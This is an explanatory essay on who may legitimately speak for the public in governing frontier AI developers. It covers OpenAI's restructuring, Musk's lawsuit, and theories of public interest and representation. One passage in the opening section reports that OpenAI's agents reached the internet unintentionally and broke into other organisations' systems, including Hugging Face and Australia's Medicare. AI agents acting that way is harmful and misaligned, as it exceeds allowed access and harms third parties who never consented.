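# Who should speak for the public in governing AI developers

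## The companies, their critics and the dispute over who speaks for the public

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. These systems learn from very large amounts of text and other data, and can then write, program, answer questions or operate other software. OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, is the best known. Its rivals include Google, Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded, and xAI, which belongs to the entrepreneur Elon Musk. Investors, founders and directors decide what these companies do, and most of the people affected have no vote. Competitors, the companies' own leaders, staff, campaigners and state officials all offer to speak for those people. They disagree about what the public needs, and often about who is entitled to say.

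There are few such companies because the work is so expensive. OpenAI took in about $10 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026 but had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*, citing CNBC. That loss excludes a further $2.6 billion in shares paid to staff. Outside investors cover the gap. In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced $122 billion in new capital commitments. These investors expect a return, and much of the dispute described here concerns how that expectation affects a company that began as a charity.

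Some decisions of a frontier developer affect people well beyond its customers. The most familiar is when to release a model, to whom and with what restrictions. OpenAI initially said it intended to share its research, but later restricted access to its most capable models, citing both competition and safety. Outsiders have a stake either way, because an open release gives criminals the same tool as hospitals, while a restricted one lets the company choose who benefits.

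A developer also decides whether to continue, slow or pause training and testing before a model goes on sale. That decision can harm people outside the company too. In mid-2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents (programs in which a model carries out tasks on its own) reached the internet, which OpenAI had not intended, and broke into other organisations' systems. Their targets, none of which had agreed to take part in an experiment, included Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

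Developers also decide how their products behave, for instance how a chatbot should respond to a child or to someone in despair. OpenAI told investors that about 100 million people pay for ChatGPT and that they make up 8.5 percent of its weekly users, which implies roughly 1.2 billion users a week. With that many users, a small change in the chatbot's tone can affect the public much as a social policy would. Eight American states sued the company in October 2026, claiming that ChatGPT harms children. Developers also choose their customers. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all accepted contracts from the United States Department of Defense in 2025.

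### OpenAI's changes of legal form

Many of the disputes in this field concern OpenAI, because its founders said at the outset whom it should benefit. Musk, Sam Altman, Ilya Sutskever, Greg Brockman and several others set it up in December 2015 as a nonprofit, with Musk and Altman as co-chairs. A nonprofit has no shareholders, and its directors must use its assets for its stated purpose. OpenAI's purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can match people across most intellectual work, "benefits all of humanity". Backers pledged $1 billion, but tax filings show that only $133 million had arrived by 2021. Musk left the board in 2018.

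In 2019 the nonprofit created a for-profit subsidiary that, unusually, capped investors' returns at 100 times their investment. Gains above the cap were to go to the nonprofit, according to Ámbito's *Microsoft generó u$s10.000 millones con OpenAI en un trimestre*. The subsidiary let OpenAI raise money from venture funds and pay staff in equity, as its competitors did, while the nonprofit kept control. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year. Its total investment later passed $13 billion, and The Decoder reports that by then it claimed roughly 49 percent of the subsidiary's profits.

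The cap and the nonprofit's control made it harder to raise more money. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, remove the cap and end the nonprofit's control. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose along with shareholders' returns, though the directors largely decide how much weight to give it. Former employees and outside groups objected, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware, the states' chief legal officers, took an interest. In May 2025 OpenAI gave up the full separation. The business would still become a public benefit corporation, but the nonprofit would keep control of it.

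OpenAI completed that version on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit is now the OpenAI Foundation and the business is OpenAI Group PBC. According to *Our structure*, OpenAI's own account, the two have the same mission, and the Foundation controls the business through its right to appoint every director and replace them at any time. That right does not depend on how many shares the Foundation owns, which matters because its stake has probably been shrinking.

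| Holder | 28 October 2025 | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% | about 23% (estimate) |
| Microsoft | about 27% | 24% |
| Employees and other investors | 47% | about 53% (estimate), including about 13% for SoftBank |

The figures for 2025 are OpenAI's. The September 2026 figure for Microsoft comes from Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026). The figure for SoftBank, a Japanese investment group that has put $64.6 billion into OpenAI, comes from SoftBank's statement of 1 October, as reported in Arab 48's *بمشاركة "سوفت بنك" و"إم جي إكس* (2026). The estimate for the Foundation assumes that new share issues diluted its stake in the same proportion as Microsoft's.

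The parties are more entangled than their ownership percentages suggest. Microsoft is OpenAI's shareholder, computing supplier and competitor. Infobae reports that Microsoft booked $10 billion in revenue from its agreements with OpenAI in the quarter to September 2026, nearly 11 percent of its total revenue.

The end of the profit cap changed what the charity stands to gain. Under the old rules, the nonprofit had a claim on whatever was left after investors had reached their limits, which might have been nothing if the company did modestly well and a very large sum if it did extremely well. It now holds ordinary shares, which gain value with any rise in the price, and a warrant that gives it more shares if the price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. Bret Taylor (2025), who chairs OpenAI's board, makes the company's case in *Built to benefit everyone*. He argues that the better the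 business does, the more the Foundation will have for its philanthropy, beginning with a $25 billion commitment to health research and protection against the risks of AI. He does not discuss the drawback that a charity whose wealth rises with the share price has a financial reason to go easy on the company it supervises.

The Foundation began 2025 with about $14 million and ended it with shares and share rights worth about $167 billion, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). It is the largest charity in the United States by estimated assets, and it gave away about $41 million in 2025. The gap between its wealth and its giving is partly a matter of timing, because nearly all its wealth is stock in a company that is not yet publicly traded. OpenAI filed confidentially for a public offering in June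 2026, and Altman, its chief executive, has since said that the listing will not come before 2027.

### Six kinds of claimant

During these changes, many people have said what the public is owed. They fall into six groups, which differ in what they know, what they can do and what they stand to gain.

Rival founders accuse a competitor of betraying the public, and Musk is the prominent example. He was one of OpenAI's main early funders, and in 2024 he sued it for abandoning its charitable purpose. He lost in May 2026 because he had filed too late. He also has a commercial interest in the dispute. His company SpaceX names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as key AI competitors in its share offering documents, according to Mint's *After Anthropic, OpenAI files for IPO that could top $1 trillion*.

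Company executives present their firms' plans as good for everyone. When OpenAI announced its filing for a public offering, Altman published a post arguing that AI should be broadly distributed and that no handful of companies or governments should control it, according to Business Today's *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power* (2026). He may well believe this, but the view also suits a company that sells AI to as many people as it can reach.

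Current and former employees can report what they have seen inside AI companies. Jan Leike, a leading safety researcher, warned when he left OpenAI in 2024 that the company was putting growth ahead of safety, according to The Decoder. Such people often know more than any outsider, but they have seen the company from only one position and may hold shares or grievances.

Nonprofit groups campaign for a cause and usually have no shares to protect, though they do have donors. OpenAI sent subpoenas, which are legal demands for documents, to six organisations that opposed its restructuring. The organisations described the subpoenas as an attempt to silence critics.

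Public officials get their powers from a constitution or a statute. The attorneys general of California and Delaware negotiated with OpenAI for nearly a year before the restructuring went through. Taylor, the head of OpenAI's board, acknowledges that the company made several changes as a result and says that "the public we serve" is better off for them. He thus claims the public as his own constituency while crediting elected officials with improving the deal.

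Citizens can also speak for themselves when someone consults them directly. In 2023 Anthropic and a nonprofit, the Collective Intelligence Project, asked roughly 1,000 Americans what rules a chatbot should follow and trained an experimental model on the answers. Anthropic, however, chose to hold the exercise and could decide what to do with the result.

The groups overlap. Altman runs the business and also sits on the board of the charity that controls it. Musk is a rival and a former donor. The government may also become an investor, since OpenAI was discussing a possible government stake in the company with the Trump administration in June 2026, according to Mint. The groups also rely on one another. In April 2025 former OpenAI employees backed an open letter, *Not For Private Gain*, which asked the two attorneys general to step in. The former employees could not stop the restructuring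 themselves, so they took their inside knowledge to officials who needed it and had the power to act.

### Who may act, who should be believed, who is entitled to decide

Arguments about these claimants tend to confuse three separate questions. Standing concerns who may act. In law, it is the right to bring a particular claim before a court, and rules about property, charities and procedure determine who has it. Credibility concerns whom to believe, and depends on what speakers know, what reasons they have to distort the truth, and whether anyone can check what they say. Legitimacy concerns who is entitled to decide for everyone else, and rests on things like election, lawful appointment or a fair procedure open to the people affected.

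In Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, an advisory jury found that he had waited too long to sue, and the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, accepted the verdict and dismissed his claims about the nonprofit mission, SFist reports. Because the ruling was about timing, it left open whether OpenAI had wronged the charity. Someone with the same complaint who had filed earlier could have got a different result.

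Whether to believe Musk is harder to say and depends on the statement. OpenAI's lawyers told the jury that he sued out of sour grapes and for his own gain. They also produced evidence that in 2018 he had agreed that OpenAI probably needed a for-profit arm and large investors. That is good reason to discount his account of his motives and of what the founders promised one another. But the trial also brought out documents that Musk did not write, including the personal work journals of Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI. Those journals are as good evidence as they would be if a disinterested scholar had found them.

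Musk plainly has no right to decide what benefits humanity, and winning his lawsuit would not have given him one. He wanted the court to reverse the restructuring, and a judge would have ordered that remedy under charity law. Nobody gains the right to decide by donating early or by being correct about a rival.

Other claimants combine expertise and authority differently. Leike's warning deserves attention because he worked on the problem he described, but his expertise gave him no authority to set policy for the public. The attorneys general of California and Delaware hold elected office and can act in court, but they may understand a frontier model less well than a junior engineer does, and they must get their facts from people with interests of their own. An objection on one point therefore often leaves the others unsettled. If OpenAI's charge of sour grapes is true, Musk's word carries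 less weight, but the charge doesn't show that the charity received fair value for what it gave up, or that OpenAI's own directors are the right people to judge.

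## What the public interest is, and what it takes to represent it

Someone who claims to speak for the public says what would be good for the public and implies that they have some right to say so on other people's behalf, or are at least fit to.

### Rival theories of the public interest

The philosopher Virginia Held sorted theories of the public interest into three families in *The Public Interest and Individual Interests* (1970). On a preponderance theory, a policy is in the public interest when the individual interests in its favour outweigh those against it. On a common-interest theory, the policy must be in the interest of every member of the public. On a unitary theory, a policy is in the public interest when a single moral standard for the whole community requires it, and people who want something else are either mistaken about their own good or want something they ought not to have.

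These theories call for different evidence. A preponderance theorist needs surveys or estimates of costs and benefits, while a unitary theorist needs a moral argument, which no survey could refute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Common Good* separates the common good from the notions of the good that welfare economists use. On that distinction, showing that a policy raises total welfare is not enough to show that it serves the common good.

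Very few policies benefit everybody, which seems to make the common-interest theory useless. The British political philosopher Brian Barry addressed this problem in the 1960s by narrowing the interests that count. In his account, a policy is in the public interest if it is in the interest of each person as a member of the public. A man who lets out a flat next to a proposed fire station may lose rent because of the sirens, but as a member of the public he gains from a quick response to fires. Only that gain bears on the public interest in Barry's sense. Similarly, a shareholder in a frontier developer has an interest in early sales that most people lack, but she shares everyone's interest in hospitals and banks whose computers work.

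Barry's account identifies the interests that people share, but it does not establish how heavily those interests should weigh against large private gains and losses. It also does not resolve cases where people's interests as members of the public diverge.

### One hundred people and an early release

Suppose a developer can release a new model now, and the release affects 100 people. Sixty gain 1 unit each, say because the model saves them time at work. Thirty lose 1 unit each, perhaps in lower pay. Ten lose 5 units each because criminals use the model to empty their bank accounts. If the developer holds the model back, nobody gains or loses.

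A head count and a sum are both preponderance tests, and here they give opposite results. Sixty people do better with the release and forty do worse, so release wins a vote by 60 to 40. But the gains total 60 units and the losses 80, a net loss of 20. Even if the sixty gave up all their gains, they could not fully compensate the forty.

The sum also depends on how much each of the ten would lose, which is hard to know in advance. If each lost 3 units instead of 5, the total would be zero, and with any smaller loss it would favour release. Two people who both want the greatest total benefit can therefore disagree about the release because they expect different amounts of harm to the ten. They must also agree on a common scale, on which one person's empty bank account counts as much as the time that five others save.

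The common-interest theory does not settle whether to release, because neither choice is in everyone's interest. Forty people lose if the release goes ahead, and sixty miss a benefit if it does not. A unitary theorist needs a moral principle to reach a verdict. Someone who believes that nobody may impose a grave loss on a few people for the convenience of many will oppose the release, while someone who believes that useful knowledge belongs to everyone may support it. Counting the people who gain and lose does not show which principle is right.

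The 100 people might still share an interest in how the developer reaches its decision. Suppose an independent inspector could examine the model first. Each person loses 0.1 units because of the delay, but the inspector finds the flaw that the criminals would have exploited, and the developer repairs it.

| Group | Release at once | Release after inspection |
|---|---|---|
| 60 who save time | +1 each | +0.9 each |
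| 30 who lose pay | −1 each | −1.1 each |
| 10 whom criminals would rob | −5 each | −0.1 each |
| Total for all 100 | −20 | +20 |

The inspection improves the total by 40 units, but if people already know their own position and can choose only between release now and release after the inspection, 90 out of 100 would vote against it. The sixty would rather have the model at once. The thirty would prefer no release at all, but the delay would leave them slightly worse off too.

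The result is different if nobody knows in advance which group they will fall into. Without the inspection, each person has a 60 percent chance of gaining 1 unit, a 30 percent chance of losing 1 and a 10 percent chance of losing 5, for an average loss of 0.2 units. With the inspection, each person gains 0.2 units on average. All 100 people now have the same reason to want the inspection, simply as people whom the release might affect. This is close to the kind of interest Barry had in mind.

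This agreement depends partly on the inspector's skill. If the inspection costs 0.1 units a head, it beats an immediate release only if it catches the flaw more than one time in five, and beats holding the model back altogether only if it does so more than three times in five. The agreement also depends on real uncertainty about who will lose. If the same ten people are at risk every time, such as elderly customers whom fraudsters prefer, the other ninety can work out that they are paying for someone else's protection. They may still think they ought to pay, but for a moral reason rather than a shared interest.

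Barry Bozeman, an American scholar of public administration, defines the public interest partly by procedure. *Impact Matters!* (Züger, State and Winter, 2026) quotes him as saying that people pursue it by "using open minds and sound, fair procedures" to approach an ideal that they discover partly through the procedure. On this view, a table of gains and losses can't settle what the public interest is before the people concerned have argued about it. The thirty who lose pay might care more about having time to retrain than about the money. The sixty might accept a delay once they had heard from the ten.

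Züger and colleagues developed a method for auditing AI projects that claim to do good, though they do not think an audit can certify that a project is in the public interest. They look for a public argument for using AI at all, equal treatment, a meaningful say for the people affected, technical safeguards, and access for outsiders who want to check the results. The essay *Realizing the public interest* draws on a related idea, in which decision-makers examine everyone's preferences impartially, seek as broad a compromise as they can, and remember that they may have overlooked someone.

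However, a procedure needs a standard of fairness that comes from outside it. Majority voting is fair by some standards, yet in the example it would have defeated the inspection by 90 votes to 10. Züger and colleagues report that many theorists therefore combine fair procedures with fixed norms such as justice. That seems right, but people have to choose the norms, which brings back some of the moral argument.

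OpenAI's stated purpose, to benefit "all of humanity", sounds like a common-interest standard. But Bret Taylor defends the company's restructuring on the ground that a richer business will mean a richer charity, which is an argument about total benefit. That argument could succeed even if the new structure left some people worse off, so it doesn't show that the structure benefits everyone. Independent inspection is easier to defend as a shared interest, because people who disagree about a release can still want to know what is being released.

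### What makes someone a representative

The American political theorist Hanna Pitkin set the terms of the modern debate about representation in *The Concept of Representation* (1967). She defined representing people as making them present again where they are absent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation*, she distinguished several ways of doing this, each of which raises a different question about a would-be representative.

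Authorization concerns how a representative got the position, whether by election, appointment or, in some proposals, selection by lot. Accountability concerns whether the people represented can punish a representative who ignores them. A person can also represent a group by resembling its members, sharing their experiences or standing for them as a symbol. Pitkin gave most weight to acting for others, which she defined as "acting in the interest of the represented, in a manner responsive to them".

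A person may have one of these qualifications and lack the rest. OpenAI's directors have authorization, but it comes from the OpenAI Foundation, not from humanity. A parent whose child came to harm after using a chatbot resembles other parents in that position, even if none of them chose her to speak. Pitkin also saw that authorization and accountability set no standard for how well a representative behaves. An official can hold a position legitimately, and be removable by others, while doing the job badly.

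The political scientist Jane Mansbridge distinguishes two meanings of accountability: representatives explain what they have done and why, or others can sanction them for doing wrong. Taylor's published case for OpenAI's restructuring is accountability in the first sense, but members of the public who find it weak cannot vote him off the board. Mansbridge does not think sanctions are always the best tool, because they often fail. She argues that when people can choose a representative who already wants what they want, they may do better to put their effort into that choice and then rely on explanation, with sanctions in reserve. The public did not choose OpenAI's board, so it cannot rely on this approach either.

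Michael Saward, a British political theorist, objects that Pitkin treats the people represented as already known. Saward (2006), in *The Representative Claim*, argues that representatives also create a picture of the people they speak for, and that this picture is always selective. He breaks a claim to represent into five elements: a maker puts forward a subject, which stands for an object, which is related to a referent, and the maker offers the claim to an audience. In Altman's post about OpenAI's public offering, Altman is the maker and his company is the subject. The object is a humanity that wants as many people as possible to have AI. The referent is the world's actual population, some of whom would rather have less AI, and the audience includes investors and governments.

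Critics can examine the gap between the object and the referent. Saward recalls that Michael Howard, who led Britain's Conservatives into the 2005 election, portrayed the public as deeply worried about immigration, and that voters largely did not respond as that portrayal suggested. Howard soon learned this from the election. In the 100-person example, a developer might describe the group as eager users and a campaigner might describe it as potential victims, but each description would leave some people out.

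Saward calls people's replies to such portraits "reading back", as when someone retorts that the speaker has no business telling her what she wants. He also warns that a claim can silence the people it describes, because the speaker speaks in their place. He therefore argues in *Making Representations* that a claim gains some democratic legitimacy when the appropriate constituency accepts it under certain conditions. *What's going on in representation* urges observers to ask what the people described think of the claim and whether they have a chance to answer it.

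This test works better for a trade union than for humanity. Union members can meet, complain or leave. Nobody can gather eight billion people to accept or reject OpenAI's idea of what benefits them, and buying a subscription is poor evidence that the buyer agrees with the company's view of the future. Claims to speak for a smaller group, such as artists whose work developers used for training, are easier to check.

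The political theorist Laura Montanaro studies people and organizations that appoint themselves as representatives, such as Oxfam, Amnesty International and the musician Bono. In *The democratic legitimacy of 'self-appointed' representatives*, she observes that most standard accounts count them as non-democratic, however much good they do, because no formal process authorizes them or holds them to account. In her later book, *Who Elected Oxfam?*, she argues that they are nevertheless representatives and that some of them represent people democratically. Her position allows for bad self-appointed representatives as well as good ones.

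People can become representatives of others without volunteering. *Speaking for Others* (Salkin 2024) defines an informal political representative as someone whom an audience treats as speaking or acting for others on a public matter, although no systematic election or selection gave them that role. Salkin's simplest case is a neighbour who goes to a council meeting to make a personal complaint. If the councillors take the complaint as the whole neighbourhood's, they have made the neighbour its representative. A researcher who leaves an AI company could likewise become a representative of AI researchers in general if a legislative committee took his views as theirs.

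Salkin sees benefits in the practice. Elected politicians avoid some causes because they would lose votes. Her example is registered sex offenders, for whom few legislators speak even when housing restrictions leave these people with nowhere to live. Unelected advocates can take up such causes because they have no seat to lose. But the same freedom lets informal representatives misdescribe a group, favour some members over others or turn attention to themselves. They can also take a place that someone more suitable would have filled. The journalist George Monbiot reported complaints from activists that world leaders listened to Bono as the voice of the poor and so did not invite the poor to speak.

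To address these dangers, Salkin argues that informal representatives have duties to consult the people they speak for where they can, be open with them, welcome their criticism and tolerate dissent. Audiences have duties too, since they make someone a representative by treating them as one. A reporter who presents one former employee as speaking for a company's staff has some responsibility to find out whether the staff agree.

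### "Nobody elected them"

*The Economist* asked "Who elected Oxfam?" in September 2000, when companies and governments were making concessions to campaign groups that the groups had not won at the ballot box. People make the same objection, that nobody elected them, to both AI companies and their critics.

1. People who tell a company or a government what the public needs are acting as the public's representatives.
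2. Representatives are legitimate only if the people they represent have authorized them and can hold them to account.
3. Only elections, or appointments by elected officials, give the public that kind of control.
4. Nobody elected the founders, campaigners and employees who speak about AI, and no elected official appointed them.
5. Therefore they may not speak for the public.

Premise 1 is weaker than it looks. *The Misuse of Power, Not Bad Representation* (Rubenstein 2014) cites a survey in which fewer than 10 percent of the international aid organizations examined claimed to speak for the global South or its organizations. An engineer who warns that a model can break into banks may likewise be reporting a fact without claiming to represent anyone.

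Jennifer Rubenstein, a political theorist at the University of Virginia, finds fault with three ways to decide whether representation has taken place. If it depends on what speakers call themselves, they can escape criticism by denying that they represent anyone. If it depends on what the audience thinks, speakers have no say in the standard others apply to them. The last test is whether a speaker has made claims to a third party about a group's interests or preferences. But the same words may also be a factual report or a contribution to debate, and the test does not show which description to use when judging the speaker.

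Premise 2 is most plausible for people who make decisions that bind others, and much less so for people who merely argue. Children cannot vote, and future generations cannot authorize anybody, so a strict reading would leave both with no legitimate advocate except officials whom other people elected. Premise 3 leaves out other forms of control. The political scientists Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane list seven, including courts, funders, markets, supervising bodies, fellow organizations and the fear of a bad reputation. A nonprofit that publishes false claims about an AI company may lose its donors or face a libel suit. But neither threat puts it under the public's control, and a donor may even reward it for exaggerating.

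Premise 4 is true of Musk and most campaigners, but also of the people who run frontier developers. If being unelected disqualified people from speaking about the public interest, it would disqualify Altman and Taylor as well as their critics, and Altman and Taylor also make decisions that affect the public. The argument therefore doesn't favor a company over its opponents.

Someone the public has not authorized has no right to make binding decisions in its name, and should not present a personal opinion as the public's. That person can still report facts, criticise a company or ask an official to act.

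### Judging advocates by their use of power

Rubenstein thinks critics should judge an international aid organization mainly by whether it misuses any "quasi-governmental" power it has, and that the question about elections distracts from this. In her view, an organization has such power when it can shape the policies and practices of coercive institutions, either directly or through public opinion. She reaches these views through two cases.

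In 2010 the United States Congress passed the Dodd-Frank financial reform act. Section 1502, on "conflict minerals" from the Democratic Republic of Congo, required companies to investigate where their minerals came from and whether the trade financed fighting. Two advocacy organizations, ENOUGH and Global Witness, wrote it with the campaigner John Prendergast. According to Rubenstein, they also helped shape the list of speakers when regulators discussed how to apply it, though ENOUGH denied involvement in the event. Congolese activists and outside scholars had warned that mining companies would leave and tens of thousands of miners would lose their jobs. Rubenstein judges that this largely happened, but notes that ENOUGH disagreed and that the evidence might change.

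In 2011, Oxfam and three Ghanaian organizations published a report attacking Ghana's national health insurance scheme. The insurance authority had implied that the scheme covered 62 percent of the population, but the report put the figure as low as 18 percent. Ghanaian officials denounced the report, but the authority later changed its method and produced a much lower estimate. Nobody had elected Oxfam in Ghana or ENOUGH in Congo, but Rubenstein thinks Oxfam behaved better than ENOUGH and uses four standards to explain why.

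Most importantly, advocates should not do serious harm to the basic interests of poor or marginalized people, and their campaigns should do such people more good than harm overall. Next in importance, advocates should avoid displacing those people or their more legitimate representatives. ENOUGH and Global Witness could answer a charge of bad representation by saying that they had only offered expert advice, but this would not answer the charge that they took a place in the debate that Congolese organizations could have used to contradict them.

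Rubenstein's third standard concerns an organization's capacity for arbitrary interference, which is the ability to affect people significantly without any pressure to consider their interests and preferences. She objects to this power even when the organization does not use it. People who live under it have a reason to flatter whoever holds it. A Congolese civic leader said his colleagues were unhappy with the two organizations but ready to work with them because they were so influential. Oxfam had less of this power in Ghana, where officials and citizens could and did argue back.

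The last standard is wariness about "lowball" offers, which a poorer partner accepts from a rich organization only because unjust circumstances have left it with nothing better. Such an offer may take advantage of the poorer partner even if it leaves both sides better off. Rubenstein puts the standards in rough order of importance, but she allows that severe displacement could be worse than modest harm to basic interests.

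Her approach still raises some of the older questions. To apply the rule about basic interests, critics must decide what those interests are and how to weigh one person's loss against another's gain, which is the problem of the 100 people again. To say that an advocate has displaced a *more legitimate* representative, they need some idea of what makes a representative legitimate. Rubenstein's approach still has an advantage, because critics can often see harm, exclusion or fear without first settling these questions. She wrote about aid organizations and only suspected that some of her arguments would apply to others, so applying them to AI companies and their critics needs its own defence.

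### A founder, a nonprofit, an employees' letter and an elected official

Musk has no electoral mandate, so the simple argument rules him out as a spokesman. Judged by his power, he is a more mixed case. He needed a court order to undo OpenAI's restructuring, and the judge dismissed his claims. Oxfam faced a similar constraint in Ghana, where others could examine its argument and refuse to act on it. Altman is also a founder, but no judge has to approve a change in how ChatGPT answers more than a billion people a week. By Rubenstein's third standard, Altman's position calls for closer scrutiny than Musk's did in the restructuring dispute. Musk is more open to criticism for displacement, because a public fight between two famous founders can leave little attention for the people the charity exists to benefit.

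Nonprofits that campaign against OpenAI resemble Rubenstein's cases most closely. They have no electoral mandate either, but they mostly have to persuade officials who can refuse. They would be acting more like ENOUGH and Global Witness if they drafted an AI law, helped choose the witnesses and kept out workers or parents who disagreed with them. A rich national group that paid a small local one to sign a finished text would also have to guard against lowballing.

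The OpenAI Foundation is also a nonprofit, and it has a lot of money to give away. A patients' group or research institute that hopes for a grant has a reason to soften its criticism of OpenAI, even if nobody at the Foundation ever asks it to. Rubenstein describes this effect, in which people try to avoid displeasing an influential organization. A test based only on elections would treat the Foundation and a campaign with three employees as equally unauthorized, despite the difference in what each can do to other people.

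The former OpenAI employees who backed *Not For Private Gain* had even less power of their own, and they left the decision to the two attorneys general. Rubenstein treats pressing officials to serve their constituents better as a distinct kind of advocacy, and she thinks the advocate's own mandate matters less when the official already has democratic authority to take the action. A request to enforce existing charity law fits that description better than a request for a new policy that no voter has considered. The signatories could still mislead people if they let reporters treat them as the voice of all OpenAI staff, some of whom may have favoured the restructuring. They could avoid this by saying whom they had consulted.

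An elected official passes the simple test, which doesn't cover how the official then behaves. But officials can impose penalties and change the law, so misuse of their position matters more than misuse of a campaigner's. If the 100 people in the example were the electorate, a politician could win 60 votes by promising an immediate release and leave ten people badly hurt. The people affected may also live elsewhere. *Cities, Structural Power, and the All-Affected Principle* (Hayward, 2024) roughly states the principle that people should have an equal hand in shaping the collective norms that significantly affect them. A state legislator who votes on rules for a model with users around the world answers to only a small fraction of them. The members of Congress who passed Section 1502 were elected, but the Congolese miners whose work was at stake could not vote for or against them.

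## Standing in court: Musk's suit against OpenAI

American courts have traditionally granted few people other than public officials standing to sue a charity for betraying the public. Elon Musk's suit tested whether a donor who had become a rival could hold OpenAI to its charitable purpose.

### Who may sue a charity

If directors misuse an ordinary company's assets, its shareholders can sue them. A charity has no shareholders, and the people it exists to help are often too numerous or too hard to identify to act together. A patient who might one day benefit from medical research could hardly prove that a misspent grant harmed her personally. American states therefore leave most enforcement to the attorney general, who sues on the public's behalf. This protects charities from lawsuits by strangers, but a breach can go unchallenged if the attorney general has too few staff or other priorities.

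These cases often concern a charitable trust, which is property that someone holds for a charitable purpose and that a court can protect. The person whose gift creates the trust is called the settlor. OpenAI began as a nonprofit corporation, but a corporation can hold a gift in trust if the donor gave it for a specific purpose. Musk claimed to be the settlor of such a trust.

In an order of 15 January 2026, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who heard Musk's case in federal court, explained how California had widened standing (FindLaw, *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*). Until 1964, only the attorney general could enforce a charitable trust. In *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians & Surgeons*, the state's Supreme Court extended the right to anyone with a "sufficient special interest" in the trust, such as a trustee. The justices saw practical difficulties in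 leaving all enforcement to one official. They also wanted to protect charities from harassment, but they expected little of it from trustees, who are few and already responsible for the charity's affairs. Justice Roger Traynor remarked that donors who had earmarked their gifts had an interest too, though the decision did not depend on it.

In 2005, a California appeal court let a donor sue to enforce the terms of its own gift, in *L.B. Research & Education Foundation v. UCLA Foundation*. The donor had endowed a professorship in heart and chest surgery at the University of California, Los Angeles. If UCLA broke the terms, the money was to go to another Californian medical school. By Gonzalez Rogers's account, UCLA accepted the gift and then failed to appoint anyone qualified. UCLA argued that only the attorney general could sue, but the court disagreed.

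Lawyers also look to the Restatement of Trusts, a summary of the law by judges, professors and practitioners that courts often follow although no legislature enacted it. Its position on settlors, the donors who create trusts, expressly changed between section 391 of the second edition (1959), which denied them the right to sue, and section 94 of the third (2012), which allows them to sue. The commentary supports donors' standing because society has an interest in honouring donors' reasonable expectations and because charitable trusts need more enforcement than officials alone provide. A donor who sues under this rule is therefore enforcing a private expectation partly for the public's benefit.

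OpenAI objected that *Holt* had relied on the older edition, which excluded settlors, and that California's courts had never adopted the change. Gonzalez Rogers replied that those courts treat trust law as still developing, and that an appeal court had used the updated section in 2022, in a dispute within Narcotics Anonymous. OpenAI also pointed out that the UCLA donor had a contract stating where the money would go if the university failed. She answered that the money would have gone to another medical school, so *L.B. Research* did not depend on the donor getting anything back. Her reading of the cases is reasonable, but OpenAI's objection has some force because the edition *Holt* followed expressly excluded settlors, and a higher court could still side with OpenAI.

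California's attorney general can also allow a private person, called a relator, to sue in the name of the state. Musk tried to sue both as a relator and as a donor. A donor with standing brings his own claim rather than the public's, and he needs only a judge who accepts it, not the attorney general's permission.

### The gifts and the founders' assurances

Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million, according to FindLaw's text of the January order. That included $5 million a quarter in 2016 and 2017, and $12.7 million in rent for its offices up to September 2020. Varona (2025), in *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*, puts the total at over $44 million. Even the lower figure is more than a quarter of the $133 million in donations OpenAI had received by 2021.

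In 2017 the founders concluded that they would need far more money than donors were likely to give. Greg Brockman, Sam Altman and Ilya Sutskever appeared to favour adding a for-profit affiliate. Musk suggested attaching OpenAI to Tesla, which would serve as its "cash cow". On 20 September he told the others by email that they could leave to do something on their own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit. He said he would give nothing more until they firmly committed to staying, because otherwise he was a fool providing free funding for a startup. Altman replied the next day that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" Brockman sent a similar assurance through Shivon Zilis, who worked for Musk and sat on OpenAI's board.

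Brockman was less sure in private. Musk's lawyers obtained his personal notes through discovery, in which each side of a lawsuit must hand over relevant documents. In September 2017 he called it the only chance "to get out from Elon" and asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" After a meeting with Musk on 6 November, he concluded in his notes that he and Sutskever "truly want the b-corp", meaning a for-profit company with a public purpose. He did not want to say that they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". He foresaw a nasty fight in which Musk would correctly say that they had not been honest with him.

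In the line that became best known, Brockman wrote that "it'd be wrong to steal the non-profit from" Musk. He added that converting the organization without him would be "pretty morally bankrupt". Days later, under the heading "our plan", Brockman wrote that "it would be nice to be making the billions".

The notes are strong evidence of one founder's state of mind, since he wrote them for himself and had no reason to make himself look bad. Gonzalez Rogers thought a jury could read them as showing an intention to deceive. But they may also show that he was reluctant to give an assurance he might break. They do not record what Musk and OpenAI agreed when Musk made his gifts, and OpenAI pointed out that most of the money had arrived before the assurances of late 2017. After leaving the board in February 2018, Musk paid just under $10 million more, all for rent.

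In the lines the judge quoted from his notes, Brockman worries about taking the nonprofit from Musk, but not about taking it from the public it was meant to benefit. The public's interest also gets limited attention in a donor's lawsuit, because much of the evidence concerns what a few founders owed one another.

Musk first sued in a California state court in February 2024, and that August he filed the federal case that went to trial. He accused Altman, Brockman and OpenAI of turning a charity into a closed, profit-making business, and accused Microsoft of helping them.

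### A judge and an attorney general reply in 2025

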